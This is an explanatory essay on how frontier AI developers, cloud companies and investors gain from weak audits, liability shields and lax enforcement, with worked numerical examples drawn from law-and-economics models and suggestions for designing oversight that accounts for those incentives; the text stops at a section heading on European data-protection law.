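# Which AI companies favour weak audits and liability, and how to design oversight with that in mind

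## What audits, liability and enforcement mean for frontier AI, and who is affected

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and government practices that apply to the most capable AI models and to the companies that train them, called frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute, and legislators have mostly used measurable quantities instead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the main thresholds. California's S.B. 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations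 and whose developer had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for its heaviest duties at 10²⁵ operations.

On public evidence, CSIS counted only three models above the higher threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably larger, because outsiders have had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, as the research organisation Epoch AI acknowledges in a note to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

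Companies have helped shape these rules from the start. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, though not every contributor endorsed every claim in it. CSIS found that largely the same few firms, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave regulators their views on all the frameworks it compared. One reason is that few people outside those firms know how the models work. The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads regulation to serve the industry's interests over the public's.

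### Audits, liability and enforcement

An audit is a check before harm happens. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. An auditor might spend three weeks trying to get the model to break into a copy of a hospital's network, then compare the results with the developer's claims about its safeguards. If the safeguards fail, the developer can fix them before any customer can use the model.

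An audit's independence depends largely on who picks the auditor. In an internal audit, the developer's own employees do the work. They know the system best, but they answer to managers who may want the model released by a certain date. In a company-hired audit, the developer chooses and pays an outside body, which has some independence but also a reason to stay on good terms with its client. In a government-assigned audit, a public authority picks the auditor or sends its own staff, and the developer cannot replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes, though it may still pay for the audit through a fee. A third-party audit is any check by a body outside the company, whether hired or assigned, so a company can truthfully support third-party audits while opposing government-assigned ones.

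Existing rules differ on whether developers must have their models evaluated by outsiders. According to CSIS, Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used it. The EU's code of practice lets a developer skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, and an executive order of June 2026 kept it that way. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release.

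Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has already caused. Suppose the model is now on sale, an intruder uses it to shut down a chain of hospitals, and the hospitals sue the developer for their losses. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by leaving out a test that its competitors run, and that this failure led to the damage. Under strict liability, even a careful developer must pay for harm its model caused, but the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a field with few settled practices.

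A liability shield is a law that bars or limits such claims. A safe harbour is a shield for firms that meet stated conditions, which could include passing an audit. In that case, a weak audit can miss problems and also remove or limit victims' right to sue.

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If the hospitals lose $3 billion and the developer has $500 million, the developer pays nothing for the remaining $2.5 billion, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent that part of the damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The problem matters for frontier AI because the potential harms are so large. The current state bills that CSIS examined define a catastrophe as at least 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage.

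Audits and liability matter only if they are enforced. Several of the state bills require every developer they cover to report a serious incident within 15 days. But a state might employ only two inspectors, bar them from reading developers' internal logs, and set the fine for failing to report at $1 million. A developer with an embarrassing incident would then compare the cost of publicity with the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the fine. If that probability is one in ten, the expected penalty is $100,000. This is an example of partial enforcement, where rules exist in law but the authorities apply them only to some firms or some duties, or inspect too rarely and fine too little to deter violations. The same reporting requirement would be a stronger deterrent if inspectors could read the logs and the fine grew with revenue.

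Anderljung and colleagues expected in 2023 that voluntary certification would not be enough without government intervention, such as licences or an authority that could identify and punish non-compliance. They also warned about overregulation. Protecting employees who report violations from losing their jobs makes detection more likely, at little public cost.

Congress can also remove state rules through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal floor blocks only weaker state rules, whereas a ceiling blocks stricter ones and leaves nothing to enforce if the federal law has no comparable duty. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light federal framework that would preempt state AI laws.

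### What the companies own and sell

Training and running frontier models takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips in data centres. A compute owner is a company that owns or controls large amounts of it, whether or not it trains models itself. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (the common unit), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. These estimates draw on sales data, analysts' reports and company filings, and they compare chips by peak specification, which does not always match useful work. The world's stock roughly tripled during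 2025, so the absolute numbers are already well out of date, though the shares probably change more slowly.

Owning compute and using it are different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates of what the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use (90% range) | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
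| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Mostly Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were in operation at the time. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, other kinds of AI model and other uses. A rule for compute owners would therefore also cover much activity unrelated to frontier models.

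Google's and Meta's AI laboratories belong to large parent companies that make their money mainly from advertising and use many of their chips to rank posts and choose advertisements. These parents have money to pay damages and other businesses to protect. Google also rents compute to outsiders, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has no cloud division.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models but own very little of the hardware that runs them. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI ended that month with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*. But a high market value does not give a company cash to spend, and both have promised much of their future income to the companies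 that supply their compute. SpaceXAI does not fit this pattern well because it belongs to SpaceX and runs mostly on its own data centres. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Cloud companies rent out computing power. According to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Cloud companies earn money both when developers train models and when customers use them, whether the models are their own, a competitor's or free to download. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to verify their customers. The state laws that followed put no duties on these operators.

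None of the state bills or EU rules in the CSIS comparison places duties on chipmakers as such, and those rules affect Nvidia mainly through its customers' budgets. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, so its sales depend heavily on how much a few cloud companies and developers build. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, so Google is a developer, cloud company and chip designer at once.

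Developers of open-weight models, such as China's DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies or watch how people use them, so a rule holding it responsible for later misuse would burden it more than a firm that keeps its model on its own servers and can cut off a customer. Some open-weight developers are also frontier developers, but others are far too small to qualify.

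Venture investors hold shares in young companies, many of which build products on someone else's model. They profit when those companies rise in value, and they normally cannot lose more than they invest. Frontier AI laws place no duties on investors, so a strict rule affects them only by lowering the share price or causing them to miss a sale.

### Cross-holdings between cloud companies and developers

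These companies' interests overlap because they own parts of one another. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when it listed on the stock market, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. Alongside the listing, a group of suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion of that, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought the rest, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and supplies much of its compute.

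Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on each sale. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that such partnerships create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

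Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, and Lichtenberg notes that the seven co-founders keep control through a special class of stock. The two companies therefore don't dictate what Anthropic says to legislators. Any influence they have comes from being suppliers that Anthropic would struggle to replace quickly. The holdings also make the two owners' positions on regulation harder to predict. A rule that held back Anthropic's Claude would help Google's Gemini compete, but it would also reduce the value of Google's stake in Anthropic and its fees from selling Claude.

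### From costs to predictions, and from predictions to design

To predict what a company will ask for, an adviser or regulator can start with what a rule would make it spend, delay, disclose or risk in court, and whether its competitors would face the same burden. The prediction may be wrong, so the next step is to compare it with the bills the company has supported and opposed, the amendments it has requested and the money it has spent on lobbying. Companies that ask for regulation need the same scrutiny. Anthropic, for example, published a model framework for legislators in 2025, and CSIS places it among the two lightest of the nine it compared.

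When developers' record matches the predicted preference for weak oversight, drafters can account for that preference in the rule itself. For example, if developers gain from choosing lenient auditors, an agency can choose the auditors instead. This safeguard does not require proof of bad faith, and it does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

A company may also oppose a rule because the rule is bad. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought S.B. 1047 too burdensome at the time. Newsom's stated objection was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false security, which does not depend on anyone's profits. A company's incentive to object is a reason to check its objection, but the adviser has to look at the rule itself to decide whether the objection is correct.

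## Working out what a firm gains from weak rules

A firm's gain from a weak rule is its expected costs under a strong rule minus its expected costs under the weak one. These costs include safety measures, damages, fines, audit fees and lost sales. Outsiders rarely know the amounts, but even with invented round numbers they can see which firms have the most at stake and which details of a bill matter most to those firms.

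### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The standard analysis of judgment-proof firms is Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that would do harm L. Society is best off when the firm minimises x + p(x)L. But a firm that has only y to lose, where y is less than L, will minimise x + p(x)y instead (assuming it cares only about its expected costs).

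Suppose an accident with a frontier model would do $100 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year. A safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. If the developer adopted it, society's net gain would be $200 million a year.

Now suppose the developer is strictly liable and has $20 billion to lose. The measure would cut its expected liability from 1% of that sum, or $200 million a year, to 0.5%, or $100 million. The developer skips the measure because it would spend $300 million to save $100 million. The measure would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $60 billion to lose, because 0.5% of $60 billion is $300 million.

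Shavell also pointed out that such firms do too many risky things in the first place. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. For an AI developer, the comparable decision is whether to release a model at all. Suppose a release would earn $600 million a year and benefit nobody else. The safety measure would cost $300 million a year and leave $500 million in expected harm, so even then the release would cost society $800 million a year. The developer with $20 billion expects to pay only $200 million, so it releases the model without the measure.

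It is hard to tell from a firm's accounts how much it has to lose. Shareholders normally lose no more than the value of their shares, which for Anthropic was $1.5 trillion when it listed. A company worth that much could sell shares or borrow to pay $100 billion in damages, so the firm with $20 billion better represents a smaller developer. But a company's value depends on future sales, and a serious accident could destroy many of those before any court ruled. The largest companies therefore become judgment-proof only if the harm is much bigger than $100 billion or the accident itself wipes out most of their value.

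### What a liability shield is worth

Under strict liability, a firm that could pay the whole $100 billion would adopt the safety measure and still expect to pay $500 million a year in damages, for a total of $800 million including the cost of the measure. With a full shield, it would pay no damages and have no financial reason to keep the measure, so the shield is worth $800 million a year to this firm. It is worth only $200 million a year to the firm with $20 billion, since that is all the firm expected to pay.

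A negligence rule changes these figures. Suppose courts define reasonable care as adopting the measure and apply this standard without mistakes. A firm that can pay in full will spend the $300 million and owe nothing after an accident, so a shield saves it $300 million. The firm with $20 billion still does better by skipping the measure and risking a lawsuit, which costs it $200 million a year on average. The table gives the results for firms of different sizes.

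| What the firm has to lose | Adopts the measure under strict liability? | Shield's yearly value under strict liability | Adopts the measure under negligence? | Shield's yearly value under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | No | $200 million | No | $200 million |
| $40 billion | No | $400 million | Yes | $300 million |
| $80 billion | Yes | $700 million | Yes | $300 million |
| $100 billion or more | Yes | $800 million | Yes | $300 million |

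The firm with $40 billion adopts the measure under negligence but not under strict liability, because taking care frees it from liability under negligence but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability. Shavell proved more generally that some firms too poor to pay for all the harm will take proper care under negligence and too little under strict liability. The disadvantage of negligence is that a careful firm does not pay for the harm that remains. Even a firm able to pay for all the harm would release the model that earns $600 million, because its own cost would be only $300 million.

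MacMinn, in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002), found that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when care costs money. In Shavell's model, care takes effort but does not reduce the firm's assets. In reality, a firm that spends money on safety has less left for victims to collect. The effect is tiny in this example, where spending $300 million on safety lowers what the firm with $20 billion expects to pay from $100 million to $98.5 million. It could matter for a start-up that spends much of its cash on safety.

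Richer firms therefore gain more from a shield, though under negligence the gain stops growing once a firm has $30 billion to lose. The gain is a smaller share of a rich firm's wealth, but a lobbying campaign costs about the same whoever pays for it, so the dollar amount probably better predicts who will run one. On this reasoning, Google, Microsoft and Meta have more to gain than a small developer facing the same risk. A shield also harms safety more at a rich firm, which would otherwise have adopted the measure. The firm with $20 billion had already skipped it, so the shield doesn't change its conduct but does leave its victims without compensation.

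A firm's ability to pay damages is not enough to deter it if victims cannot win in court. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates a firm's inability to pay from victims' inability to win, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. For example, an intruder might use several companies' models to attack a hospital, and the hospital might never learn which one mattered. If victims win damages after only half of all accidents, the measure saves even the richest firm just $250 million under strict liability, so the firm skips it.

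Courts can also wrongly blame a careful firm. If they do so for one accident in five, a firm that can pay in full expects another $100 million a year in damages under negligence. A shield is then worth $400 million to it, and a quarter of that is relief from claims it should not have lost. A company that asks for protection from unfounded lawsuits may therefore have a valid complaint, even if the shield it proposes would also bar justified claims.

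### Fines and the chance of being caught

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) is the usual starting point for thinking about fines. Becker treated breaking the law like any other economic choice, in which people compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. By this reasoning, a company complies when the expected penalty is at least as large as what it would save by evading the rule.

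Suppose that skipping a required set of tests saves a developer $50 million. A fine of $1 million won't deter it even if inspectors catch every violation, because the developer still comes out $49 million ahead. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, somewhat less than OpenAI's recent annualised revenue, a fine of 3% of turnover is $1.2 billion. The expected penalty then equals the $50 million saving when the chance of being caught is about 4.2%.

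American state laws cap fines at small, fixed amounts. California's S.B. 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the authorities could treat the skipped tests as 50 separate violations, California's fines could total $50 million, but the expected fine would be that high only if the developer were certain to be caught for every one. The EU's AI Act instead lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

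The European figure is a maximum. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of it, compliance would become cheaper for the developer in the example only once the chance of being caught reached 42%. Turnover-based fines are also weaker against small companies. A developer with $500 million in turnover could face a fine of about $15 million, which would not deter it from saving $50 million by skipping the tests, although a smaller company would probably save less.

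Companies can gain from weak enforcement even if their duties stay the same. At a 5% chance of being caught, the developer with $40 billion in turnover faces an expected penalty of $60 million for skipping the tests, so it spends the $50 million and complies. If the legislature cuts the number of inspectors and the chance falls to 2%, the expected penalty drops to $24 million, and the developer is $26 million better off skipping the tests. It could publicly support the testing requirement throughout, so an adviser who looks only at a company's position on the duties in a bill would miss this gain.

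A government with few inspectors can compensate by raising the fine, since a 2% chance of paying $2.5 billion deters as much as a 50% chance of paying $100 million. This works only up to the amount the company can pay, because of the judgment-proof problem.

### How audits and lawsuits affect each other

An audit costs a developer more than the auditor's fee. Engineers must prepare documents and give the auditor access, which takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one. If a three-week audit delays the release of a model that would earn $40 million a week, the developer could lose $120 million, though far less if customers wait. The auditor may also see training methods or model weights that a competitor would want. A developer can have good reasons to object to an audit even if its model is safe.

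The audit's findings can cost the firm more than any of this. Suppose the rich firm from the liability example faces a negligence rule, and victims can prove in only a quarter of cases that it skipped the safety measure. Its expected damages are $250 million a year, less than the $300 million the measure costs, so it skips the measure. If an auditor then reports that the measure is missing, and victims can obtain the report, their chance of winning might rise to three-quarters. Expected damages would rise to $750 million, and the firm would adopt the measure. Apart from the cost of the audit, the firm would be $50 million a year worse off and society $200 million a year better off.

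This firm would pay up to $50 million a year to keep the report secret, or to get a law that stops victims from using it in court. A developer that had already adopted the measure would want the report to be public and usable in court, because a good report would help it show that it had taken reasonable care. The firm with $20 billion would hardly be affected. Its expected damages would rise from $50 million to $150 million, still well below the cost of the measure.

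Burnat and Davidson, in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), reached a similar conclusion with a formal model of a company that sells AI to a business customer. The seller chooses how much to spend on reducing harm and how easy its system is to audit. Customers or certifiers require a minimum level of auditability, and authorities can punish the seller only when they have evidence. The seller always stops at the minimum, because going further would cost money and raise its expected penalties. It can then have all the required paperwork while doing much less about harm than it should.

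In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the ideal amount of harm reduction is 0.60 on the model's scale. A seller whose customers find it very hard to switch, and who faces no independent audit, chooses 0.23. If switching becomes easier, customers have more reason to monitor the seller, and it chooses 0.33. Adding a strong independent audit raises that to 0.60. Burnat and Davidson did not estimate these numbers from real companies, and the model has only one seller. They also warn that an audit by people who share the company's interest in looking safe would add little.

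Liability for actual harm gives the seller the same reason to act whether or not it has made its system easy to audit. Burnat and Davidson call this a stylised benchmark, because real claimants usually have to prove what caused the harm. A company that controls the evidence therefore benefits from weak audits in lawsuits as well as in dealings with regulators.

Safe harbours make the connection even closer. If a law gives a full shield to any developer that passes an audit, and the audit costs $20 million but does not check for the safety measure, the shield is worth $780 million a year to the rich firm under strict liability. If the auditor insists on the measure, the shield is worth only $480 million, because the firm must also pay for the measure. The firm therefore gains $300 million a year from an audit that does not check for the measure, which is many times the auditor's fee.

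### When to use regulation, liability or both

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four factors that should decide between rules set in advance and lawsuits after harm occurs: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

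For frontier AI, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and liability leaves them to find the best precautions. Liability also involves no legal costs if no accident happens, whereas inspectors need salaries every year. But the worst accidents could do more harm than a developer can pay for, and victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model. Both are reasons to require precautions in advance. In the 1983 working paper of the same title, Shavell concluded that direct regulation has an important place where activities create serious hazards to health or the environment, which often have these features.

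His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that using both is generally best. The earlier example shows why. A regulator that knows about the $300 million measure can require it, so the firm with $20 billion can no longer skip it. Suppose the firm's engineers then find another precaution, unknown to the regulator, that costs $50 million and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, this precaution reduces the firm's expected damages by $60 million, so the firm adopts it, and society avoids $300 million in expected harm. If the law exempted every firm that followed the regulation from all liability, the firm would have no financial reason to adopt this second precaution.

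Schwartzstein and Shleifer offer a serious argument for shielding firms from liability. They modelled courts and regulators that both make mistakes about whether a firm should have taken precautions. They found that regulation which blocks lawsuits can be efficient when the activity is worth more to society than the harm that too few precautions might cause. Suppose a model earns its developer $600 million a year but is worth $5 billion to society. Under strict liability, the developer would have to spend $800 million on precautions and damages, so it would withdraw a model that does far more good than harm. A shield would keep the model on the market, and regulation could still require the precautions.

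This argument is for replacing lawsuits with regulation, and it depends on how well regulators and courts do their jobs. It gives much less support to a bill that blocks lawsuits but requires little in return. An adviser can test a proposed liability shield by asking what precautions the law would still require and who would check them.

### Models of developers and their customers

Most frontier models reach the public through other companies' products, so those companies' incentives matter too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, like giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

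In the model, each agency's cost per unit of output is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the developer collects and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful to an agency than the agency's own. The term a is the cost that no amount of safety data can remove, b is the cost of mistakes that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces them. The developer first chooses n, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then choose k and compete for customers.

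If the developer invests more, the agencies invest less, but the total never falls. Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer expensive mistakes can take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every customer but it gets only part of that benefit through the fee it negotiates. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately and don't reach such a deal.

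In this model, minimum safety standards for the developer or the agencies never reduce safety investment. A standard below what the companies would do anyway changes nothing, and a higher one raises investment. A very strict standard can cut profits so much that agencies stop using the developer's AI or the developer leaves the market. When the agencies are already spending on safety themselves, a moderate standard for the developer raises the industry's total profit but lowers the developer's own, since the developer could have chosen that level of safety on its own. The agencies therefore have reason to support an audit requirement that the developer would rather avoid.

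Extra liability for the developer can raise or lower safety spending. It makes reducible mistakes more expensive, which encourages spending. But if it mostly covers accidents that more training can't prevent, it also makes the whole business less profitable, and safety spending can fall. This is the only case in Tsoy's model where a tougher rule reduces safety investment without anyone leaving the market. It supports a common industry objection, but only for liability that companies can do little to avoid.

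In this model, if lawmakers only move existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the developer charges the agencies a higher fee and nothing else changes. A developer therefore gains nothing by pushing liability onto its customers. This would change if the customers were small businesses that could not pay for the harm. Moving liability to a rich developer would then make it pay damages that nobody paid before, so it would have good reason to resist.

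*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak rule that applies only to a developer's customers can make products less safe. Its model also has a developer that moves first and a business that adapts the developer's product, but the two agree on how to divide the revenue before either invests. An example that fits the model's formulas shows how the rule can backfire. Revenue is four times the final level of safety and is divided equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the developer and the business each add 1 unit of safety, for a total of 2, and the developer earns a profit of 3.

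Now the government requires the business to reach a safety level of 1.8. The developer can contribute nothing to safety, because the business will still make a small profit if it does all the work. The developer earns 3.6 instead of 3, while final safety drops from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues found this effect across a wide range of settings. In one of their simulations, a rule that applied only to the adapting businesses made two of three products less safe. Adding a requirement for the developer removed the problem.

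Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost formula and lack of direct competition between customers. The timing of the negotiations probably matters too. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge customers for reducing their compliance costs. In the example with fixed revenue shares, the developer gets no reward for those savings. To judge whether a rule for customers would backfire, an adviser could therefore check whether developers' contracts let them charge more for a safer model.

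Tsoy's findings on standards also assume perfect enforcement, with fines large enough to make every audit effective, and leave out catastrophic accidents. So they are more useful for predicting how companies will handle everyday chatbot mistakes than for judging rules against the $100 billion accident.

### What the calculation leaves out

Companies can lose a lot from an accident even if nobody sues them. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a full liability shield but expects an accident to cut its value by 5%, or $75 billion, because customers and investors would lose confidence. The $300 million measure reduces that expected loss by $375 million a year, so the company adopts it anyway. Compared with strict liability, the shield still saves the company $500 million, because it doesn't have to pay for the accidents that remain. The threat to its reputation only gives a company this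 incentive if people find out what happened and which company was responsible, which depends on incident reports and audits.

Employees can leave a company they consider reckless, and replacing experienced researchers is slow and expensive. Employees may also report violations, which makes the company more likely to be caught and fined. Business customers can demand safer models or switch to another supplier, which is why the developer in Tsoy's model invests in safety even when it has no liability. In Burnat and Davidson's model, high switching costs weaken that pressure, because a customer that can't easily leave has less reason to look for problems.

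Insurers can reward safety with lower premiums if they can observe how careful a company is. But Shavell showed that judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance. If the firm with $20 billion insured itself against the full $100 billion, four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A developer's lack of insurance is therefore weak evidence that it thinks its models are safe. If the firm did buy cover but the insurer couldn't see how carefully it tested its models, the insurer couldn't reward good testing, and the firm might take less care than before.

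The people who run a company may also care about the harm itself. For the firm with $20 billion, the measure becomes worth buying once its managers count each dollar of harm the firm would never have to pay for as a loss of at least 50 cents. Shareholders may object, and competitors who care less will have lower costs, but some managers could well care that much.

Managers may also disagree about the size of the risk. If those at the $20 billion firm believe the yearly chance of an accident is 3%, they will buy the measure out of self-interest alone. If managers at a much richer firm believe it is 0.1%, they will refuse, and under strict liability they will value a shield against justified claims at only $100 million a year. When a company calls the risk negligible but still spends heavily to get a shield, a legislator can reasonably ask which lawsuits it is worried about.

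## Working out when a firm gains from strict rules on others

A company that would save money under weak rules may still prefer strict ones if they cost its competitors more. Critics often accuse the largest AI developers of this, and the accusation has a long history in economics. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

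### Why companies might ask for regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline to start in the United States since the board's creation in 1938. A licence that only established AI developers could realistically obtain would protect them from new competitors in a similar way.

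Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can defeat a much larger public. Suppose that each year a rule is worth $200 million to each of five developers and costs 130 million households $1 billion in total. Each developer will gladly pay lobbyists to defend its $200 million. Each household loses about $8 and would benefit from a victory whether or not it helped, so hardly anyone campaigns.

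Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies both arguments to technology. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, so he concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technologies to general law, such as negligence. But Olson's argument implies only that the five developers will organise, and they could do so as easily for a liability shield as for a licensing scheme. Leaving AI to the courts therefore doesn't stop companies from lobbying to change what the courts can do.

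Salop and Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm profits from a measure that raises everyone's costs if the measure raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the dominant firm's costs and $3 to its competitors'. If the market price then rises by $2, the dominant firm makes an extra $1 on every unit it still sells. Raising competitors' costs is safer than selling at a loss to ruin them, because the firm gives up no profit at the start and the competitors do not have to close. A compulsory product standard can cost nothing for a firm that already meets it.

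Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an account of how such rules win political support. In his example, Baptists have moral reasons for wanting the law to close liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers want the same law because they sell illegal liquor and would have no legal competition that day. Politicians can quote the Baptists in public and have the support of both groups. The bootleggers' support does not make Sunday closing a bad law or mean that the Baptists are insincere.

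The two groups disagree about enforcement, since only the Baptists want the police to look for illegal liquor. An AI company that supported a rule purely for commercial reasons would likewise want it to burden competitors without bringing inspectors into its own offices. The kind of enforcement a company supports is therefore a better guide to its motives than its support for the rule, although one company can easily have both commercial and moral motives.

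### What the same audit costs different developers

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to undergo audits that cost $20 million a year, including staff time. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $200 million. The table compares this law with one that exempts developers below $500 million in revenue, the threshold at which California's S.B. 53 adds heavier duties.

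| Yearly revenue | Audit's share of revenue, no exemption | Audit's share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% | 0% |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $40 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold exempts the smallest developer but not the one with $600 million in revenue. If that developer makes a profit of 10% of revenue, or $60 million, the audit costs a third of its profit. The threshold also discourages developers just below it from growing. A developer that grows from $490 million to $510 million has to spend all $20 million of the added revenue on the audit.

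Revenue thresholds solve a problem with thresholds based only on models. Dean Ball (2025) pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed technical threshold will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. Under S.B. 53, even a small developer must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents once its training passes 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also exceed the revenue threshold, so small firms will be exempt from those duties even if such training runs become cheap.

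The largest developer still has to recover its own $20 million. If it keeps half of every extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $40 million in new sales, about 7% of the competitor's $600 million. But an annual audit doesn't make each additional customer more expensive to serve, so a competitor that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices. The largest developer therefore gains customers only if the competitor closes, releases fewer models or cuts its investment.

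Delay makes the strategy much less attractive. If the audit also holds up a release, and the delay costs the large developer $120 million as in the earlier example, the developer must recover $140 million in total. It would then need $280 million in new sales, which is nearly half of the competitor's revenue.

The type of cost a rule imposes therefore matters more than how strict the rule sounds. Paperwork and auditors' fees are largely fixed, so they burden smaller firms most. Delays, damages and turnover-based fines grow with the business. Strict liability even favours smaller firms in one respect, because they are more likely to have too little money to pay the damages they owe. A large developer that wants to burden its competitors should ask for audits and reports but resist strict liability and turnover-based fines.

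A careful developer can also gain from a rule without wanting to exclude anyone. If it already spends $300 million a year on a safety measure that competitors skip, requiring the measure adds nothing to its costs and removes the competitors' price advantage. Its support for the rule is consistent with both a sincere concern for safety and a wish for higher profits. How it responds to amendments that would improve safety but raise its own costs is better evidence of its motives.

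### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

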